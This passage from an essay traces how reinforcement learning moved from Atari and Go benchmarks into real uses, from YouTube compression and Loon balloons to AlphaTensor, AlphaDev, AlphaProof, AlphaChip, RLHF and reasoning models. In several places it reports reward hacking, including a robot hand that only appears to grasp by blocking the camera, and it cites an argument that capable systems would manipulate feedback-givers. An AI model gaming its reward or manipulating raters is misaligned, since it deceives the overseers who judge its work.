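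The historian Nathan Ensmenger described the longer-term effect in *Is chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2012). Researchers had liked to compare chess to the fruit fly, the small, convenient animal that geneticists used for much of their research. Ensmenger thought the comparison was apt in a way they had not intended, because the organism a field chooses shapes what it discovers. Computer chess tournaments rewarded winning, and deep search won, so researchers worked on faster search and learned little about how people think. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had complained in 1997 that geneticists working this way would have bred fruit flies for racing.

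Simulated Atari play was easy to generate, so for years researchers accepted methods that needed 38 days of play per game, and improved their final scores much more than their speed of learning. A researcher working on a real robot, where each hour of experience wears out the machine, would have had different priorities. Atari games also suited DQN better than many practical problems would, because rewards arrive often and the screen shows nearly everything. These are reasonable inferences from the design of the benchmark, but we can't check them against how the field would have developed without Atari.

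A common test also has large benefits. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace the practice to the late 1980s, when the US government, disappointed with earlier AI research, began to fund projects that could show measured progress on set tasks. In their account, benchmarks gave a field with no agreed theory a shared measure of progress and made it easy for newcomers to contribute. But researchers had little reason to explore approaches that would score badly at first, and eventually most of them were scaling up the same kind of deep network. Koch and Peterson attribute both the rapid progress and the narrowing to the same system, which seems right for Atari too. In 2016, a student with one graphics card and a copy of Gym could test an idea against DeepMind's published numbers.

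The test's faults were also easier to find because researchers shared it. Liang's comparison of linear learning with DQN, Machado's experiments with the Brute and Agarwal's study of unreliable rankings all depended on different teams using the same games and emulator. If each laboratory had used its own tasks, those errors would probably have been just as common but much harder to detect.

Researchers have found faults in these benchmarks faster than they have corrected them. They proposed sticky actions in 2017 and Atari 100k in 2019, and both came into wide use, but Castro found that the standard libraries still used different basic settings in 2025. A group that follows the old rules can compare its results with earlier papers, so no group gains much by changing alone. ARC-AGI-3 avoids part of this problem by having one organisation run the official tests on games that nobody else can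 see. This protects the test from tuning, but outsiders have to trust the organisation's choice of set-up. In September 2026, that choice changed one model's score by 37 percentage points.

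## Use outside games: where the methods carried over

Most researchers valued Atari games and Go as a way to find methods for other problems. Outside games, these methods worked well where engineers could recreate the conditions of a game, and were less useful elsewhere until researchers combined them with language models.

### What the games had supplied

Few practical tasks have all the training advantages of Atari games and Go. An Atari emulator reproduces the game exactly and runs much faster than real time, and a computer can apply the rules of Go with very little computation. The score or the final result defines the goal. Losing does no harm, so a program can fail millions of times before it plays well.

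Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, gave the best-known early warning. Irpan worked on robots at Google, and told people who asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem that it couldn't. He thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He gave several reasons:

- Learning takes too much experience. Rainbow needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the median human score on Atari, and that was a record.
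- Other methods are often better. A planner that used a physics simulator made simulated robots run about as well as trained networks did, on 2012 hardware and without any training.
- Rewards are hard to write. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm earned reward for the height of the bottom face of a Lego block. It learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it.
- Results are unstable. When Irpan trained a program ten times to balance a pendulum, with identical settings, three of the runs failed.

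Irpan could find only two uses in real products, both at Google: cutting power use in data centres and designing image-recognition networks automatically. He also pointed out that the goal in Atari really is to maximise the score, so nobody has to design a reward. This made the benchmark convenient, but good Atari results therefore couldn't show whether a method would cope with a badly chosen reward.

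About two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of these problems. By then programs did learn from much less experience, as the Atari 100k results show. But better algorithms don't supply a simulator or a reward, and the successful applications came mostly from teams that found or built both.

### Video compression and balloons

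MuZero's first commercial use was on YouTube. A video encoder decides how strongly to compress each frame, using a number from 0 to 255. A frame that gets more data looks better but leaves less for the rest, so a program that uses too much data on a quiet opening scene will run short when the action starts. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) treated the choice of these numbers as a game with one move per frame. MuZero's search runs 200 simulations per frame, using a learned model of how the encoder will respond.

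The reward was difficult to design because the program has to produce high picture quality while keeping the file below a size limit. The team first tried adding a penalty for oversized files, but this failed because the right penalty differs from video to video. They then scored each attempt +1 or −1, much like a win or loss in Go, by comparing it with the program's own average on the same video and size limit. If both the attempt and the average keep within the limit, the program gets +1 for better quality and −1 for worse. Otherwise, it gets +1 for exceeding the limit by less than before and −1 for exceeding it by more. For example, if the limit is 500 kilobits a second and past attempts have averaged 495, an attempt at 490 with a slightly better picture earns +1, and an attempt at 510 earns −1 however good it looks.

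On 3,062 five-second test clips, MuZero needed 6.28% less data than the encoder's standard controller for the same measured quality. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. The 4% figure is the better guide to practical value because real uploads are more varied than the short test clips. Anton Zhernov, one of the developers, told Fortune (2022) that the result was "one tiny step into the real world".

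Loon, a sister company of Google, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines and could only rise or sink to find a wind blowing the right way. The team that built their controller included Bellemare, Machado and Castro, who had all worked on the Atari benchmark. The team used a distributional version of DQN, according to *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

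Nobody can fly a balloon for millions of hours to collect training data, so the researchers built a simulator from historical weather records. They added random noise to the winds so that the controller would learn to cope with conditions missing from the records. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reports a 39-day test over the Pacific in which the learned controller used less power than Loon's existing one and kept the balloon near its target more of the time. Over flights of several days or weeks, balloons stayed within 50 km of the target about 55% of the time.

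The Loon test is better evidence of transfer than the video result, because it took place in real weather, which the simulator only approximated. According to Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the company then used the method across its fleet. Alphabet, the parent company, closed Loon in 2021 because the business was not viable.

### Algorithms and proofs as games

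Some problems in mathematics and computing already resemble games, because a computer can check an answer exactly. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system built on AlphaZero that looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

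The game starts from a three-dimensional block of numbers that records which products the answer requires. On each move, the player chooses one multiplication and subtracts its contribution from the block. The player wins by reducing the block to zeros. Each move takes away one point, so the best play gives the algorithm with the fewest multiplications. Any algorithm that reaches all zeros is provably correct.

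Some positions have more than a trillion possible moves, so AlphaTensor samples moves from its network during search instead of considering all of them. It also trains on artificial examples. To make each one, the researchers picked random moves and added up their contributions to get a starting position with a known solution. Unlike the Atari programs, AlphaTensor uses one network for all the problem sizes it trained on, and training on one size helped with others.

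AlphaTensor multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, it cut the multiplications needed to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one from 80 to 76, among other gains. Communications of the ACM called the results more theoretical than practical at that point. Within days, two mathematicians in Austria, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, used a different method to save one more multiplication for two 5 × 5 matrices.

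AlphaDev applied the same approach to sorting short lists of numbers, which computers do trillions of times a day. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) let the program add one processor instruction per move and rewarded it for correct, fast code. Its code sorted three numbers with 17 instructions and five numbers with 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human versions. For routines that handle lists of varying length, measured running time fell by 4–6%. The C++ library used by millions of programmers now includes AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers.

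Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) puts the improvement in sorting at 70% for short lists. The research paper gives "up to 70%" for lists of five and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Part of the gain came from replacing the library's old code with code that never branches, a technique the best human-designed routines already used.

AlphaDev is unusual among the applications because its designers compared it with a strong alternative, a random search given at least as much computing power and time. Starting from nothing, the random search never found the best programs, although it examined up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev examined at most 12 million. When the search started from a good human solution, it matched AlphaDev on the simplest routines and used less computing power. AlphaDev stayed ahead on routines with branches, where the length of the code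 is a poor guide to its speed. Reinforcement learning therefore helped most when there was no good solution to start from or no easily computed substitute for the real goal.

AlphaProof works on mathematical proofs. Its board is Lean, software in which a mathematician writes a proof step by step and the computer checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained it in three stages:

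1. The network learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics.
2. It imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It tried to prove or disprove millions of statements with a search like AlphaZero's, and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed. Each step cost one point, which favoured short proofs.

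Go always starts from an empty board, but a theorem prover needs many different starting points. The team used a language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. An inaccurate translation was still useful, because it was a valid statement that the program could try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Combined with a second system for geometry, it reached a silver-medal score, though the computation took days and contestants have nine hours. The main reinforcement learning stage alone used about 80,000 TPU-days.

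### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip arranges the large components of a computer chip, called macros, by placing them on a grid one at a time. Google has used its layouts in its own chips. AlphaChip's designers called the layouts "superhuman", but other chip researchers doubted that reinforcement learning did better than older methods.

The critics, a group at the University of California, San Diego, compared it with simulated annealing. This method makes random changes to a layout, keeping those that improve it and some that make it worse, though fewer of these over time. In the group's first comparison, published in 2023, simulated annealing did better.

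Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not run the method as published. They said the critics had skipped training it on other chips first, which is how it learns from experience, and had stopped training too early. They said the critics had also used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, half as many graphics processors, and test chips unlike modern ones.

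These were serious faults, because a comparison that removes a learning method's earlier experience is a poor test of that method. The critics have since answered the objection about earlier experience in a revised version of their longer study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They started from the trained network that Google released in August 2024 and continued training it on each test chip, and they also trained the method from scratch. Simulated annealing still produced better layouts with much less computing, including on a design with 532 macros and a modern 7-nanometre process. Google had said that it used AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros.

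The critics have the stronger public evidence on whether the method beats simulated annealing. Google's use of the layouts shows they are good enough to manufacture, but its chip designs are confidential, so outsiders can't compare the two methods on them. Google DeepMind itself won a 2023 circuit design contest with a program that combined a new type of neural network with simulated annealing.

### Which systems descend from AlphaGo?

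In March 2026, Hassabis wrote that most of DeepMind's scientific work resulted from AlphaGo, including AlphaFold, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve. He said he knew the technology was ready for science when AlphaGo won in Seoul. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaEvolve writes and improves computer programs. In November 2026, Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, listed several systems as descendants of AlphaGo but wrote that AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve do not seem to inherit its ideas, "despite their names".

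The methods allow a judgement on each system:

| System | Learns from a reward | Tree search | Human examples in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video | Yes | Yes | No |
| Balloon controller | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaTensor | Yes | Yes | No, but artificial ones |
| AlphaDev | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Text and formal proofs |
| AlphaChip | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | Known protein structures |
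| AlphaEvolve | Not during its search | No | Text, through its language model |

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out. This is supervised learning, and the program has no reward and doesn't search a tree of moves. Dean is right about AlphaFold 2. AlphaEvolve is harder to judge. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer scores the result, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for a good move, and both use a network to narrow down a huge set of options. But AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't learn from the scores, and its method is more like simulated evolution.

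Dean's list is also slightly generous, since AlphaChip has policy and value networks but no tree search. Hassabis's account is more convincing as a history of the company. AlphaGo gave DeepMind confidence and publicity, and it gave Google a reason to keep funding the company. These helped AlphaFold, even though AlphaGo's algorithm did not.

### Learning from human preferences

Language models are the most widely used application of reinforcement learning today, and part of the method used to train them comes from experiments on Atari. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train programs on tasks for which nobody can write down a reward. Atari games already have one, the score, so the researchers hid it from the program during training and used it afterwards to measure how well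 the program had done.

A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed better behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each moment a reward that agreed with these choices. It predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that the model gives the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted probability is 73%. If the person prefers clip 2, training lowers the first total and raises the second. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning program tries to maximise the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips to compare.

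With 700 comparisons between clips, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in most of the simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward, from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. With about 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most of the seven Atari games but never matched ordinary training in Breakout or Space Invaders. In Enduro, a racing game, a program trained on human feedback beat one trained on the score. A program driving at random rarely overtakes another car, but people preferred clips in which it came closer to overtaking, and it could learn from those preferences.

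The experiments also showed that a program can earn a high learned reward without doing the intended task. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the Pong program sometimes learned to keep the ball in play without trying to score. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

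### PPO and the chat assistants

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in the same year, supplied the learning rule. It is a refinement of the policy gradient that AlphaGo used in self-play, which makes a move more likely after a win. If a program updates repeatedly on the same games, the policy can change so much that those games no longer show how it plays. PPO limits the change:

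$$L = \min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and *A*, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had an old probability of 0.20. Raising the probability to 0.24 increases *L*, but raising it further does not, so the program stops there until it has collected new experience.

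Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. Compared with two other methods, it had the highest average score over the whole of training in 30 games. But at the end of training, ACER, one of the other two, had the highest score in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO still spread, because it was simple, reliable and easy to use with large networks, and OpenAI had already used it for its Dota 2 program.

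In 2022 OpenAI combined the two ideas in InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. It trained GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict text from the internet, in three steps. First, the model learned to imitate answers that people had written. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same question, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, PPO adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

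In this set-up, the question is the starting position, each token is a move, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete, as in Go. Unlike in Go, the reward comes from a network that can be wrong. Irpan had described an early case of this problem. Salesforce trained a summarising program to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human summaries, and the program scored higher than any other version but wrote gibberish. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model moved too far from its original version, which keeps its writing similar to human text.

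### Reasoning models

A second wave of training replaced human judgement with automatic checks. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer, and it gets a reward if its answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes the tests. OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in January 2025.

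DeepSeek used GRPO, a method that generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. A right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The comparison with the group replaces the value network that PPO needs.

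DeepSeek applied this directly to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first showing it examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. The company also tried to add an AlphaGo-style tree search, but gave it up because there were too many possible continuations and it could not train a value network that reliably judged an unfinished argument. AlphaProof could use a search partly because Lean checks every step.

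| | DQN | AlphaZero | Chat assistant (InstructGPT) | Reasoning model (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | Model of human text | Model of human text |
| Reward | Change in game score | Win, draw or loss | Prediction of what people prefer | Checked answer |
| Estimate of future reward | Q-function | Value network | Value network, in training only | None |
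| Tree search | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learns from own attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Language models have little in common with DQN beyond learning from reward. They most resemble the first AlphaGo, which imitated people and then improved by trial and error. In 2018 Irpan listed this recipe, with reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step", among the more promising directions for the field. *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, in The Gradient, complained that most programs learn like a person who plays a board game without ever asking what the goal is. The recipe also answers that complaint, because a language model has already learned the rules from text before it starts learning by trial and error.

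Reinforcement learning on a language model could hardly start without pretraining on human text. A model choosing at random among 50,000 tokens would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. This is the exploration problem of Montezuma's Revenge on a far larger scale, and pretraining solves it by making sensible answers likely from the start.

Reasoning models also depend on the conditions that Irpan described. A company can have a model attempt the same problem thousands of times at no risk, and a checked answer is hard to fake. Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to build. Hassabis says that the latest versions of Google's Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, though he doesn't name them, and that one version reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

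### The era of experience and its critics

In April 2025 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton published the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI systems had learned most of what they could from human text, at least in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that systems which only imitate people can't discover much that people don't know. They said future systems should learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a program that designs materials might learn from the measured strength of those materials.

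They also criticised training on human preferences. A rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a program can't learn to prefer a plan that works but raters underestimate. Their main example of the alternative was AlphaProof, which was trained on about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton announced Oak Lab in July. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), Oak Lab aims to build a program that keeps learning while it runs and uses about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed a thorough reworking. Both companies' approaches differ from those of the large laboratories, but neither company has yet published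 results that would test the argument.

The essay's examples don't remove the obstacles that Irpan described. AlphaProof could make a hundred million attempts because Lean checks a proof quickly and a failed proof harms nobody. A health assistant would wait weeks to see whether its advice worked, couldn't try the same month again, and would have to separate its effect from everything else in a person's life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a capable program would learn to pursue the reward signal by any means available, including manipulating the people who give feedback, and that nobody knows how to write a reward that rules this out. The robot hand in front of the camera is a small example of this problem.

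Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can add to what a model has learned from human data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strictest position, that later training can only bring out abilities the model already has. *EvoLM* (2025) summarises studies on both sides. AlphaZero learned all its chess by reinforcement learning, so there is no such limit in principle. Any limit would apply to language models trained with realistic amounts of computing.

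Two controlled studies support a milder version of this claim. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that, on artificial reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning improved reasoning only when the model had already learned the basic steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that teaching a model such skills after its original training fails unless the extra training lasts about as long as the original.

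Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study this because they could control everything a model had seen and check every move. They trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games from the website Lichess, then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles using reinforcement learning with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

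Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning also performed better after it, and models trained on more games improved faster during it. Starting reinforcement learning early, from a weak model, gave poor results. But as the total computing budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights.

Shen and colleagues measured both the chance that a single attempt solves a puzzle and the chance that at least one of 16 attempts does. The second measure can reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. A model that solves a puzzle in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the first measure but often left the second almost unchanged in the larger models, which suggests that it mostly made the models more consistent at things they could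 already do.

On easy puzzles, training mainly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that the model had given less than 5%, and sometimes made a wrong favourite even more likely. The models also learned to consider more alternatives but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with solutions longer than five moves. They had no tree search, which helps AlphaZero with this kind of calculation.

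The researchers found a similar relationship in a language model with a billion weights that they trained on mathematics, so the result probably isn't specific to chess. However, they tested only one size of language model, and a billion weights is small for that kind of model.
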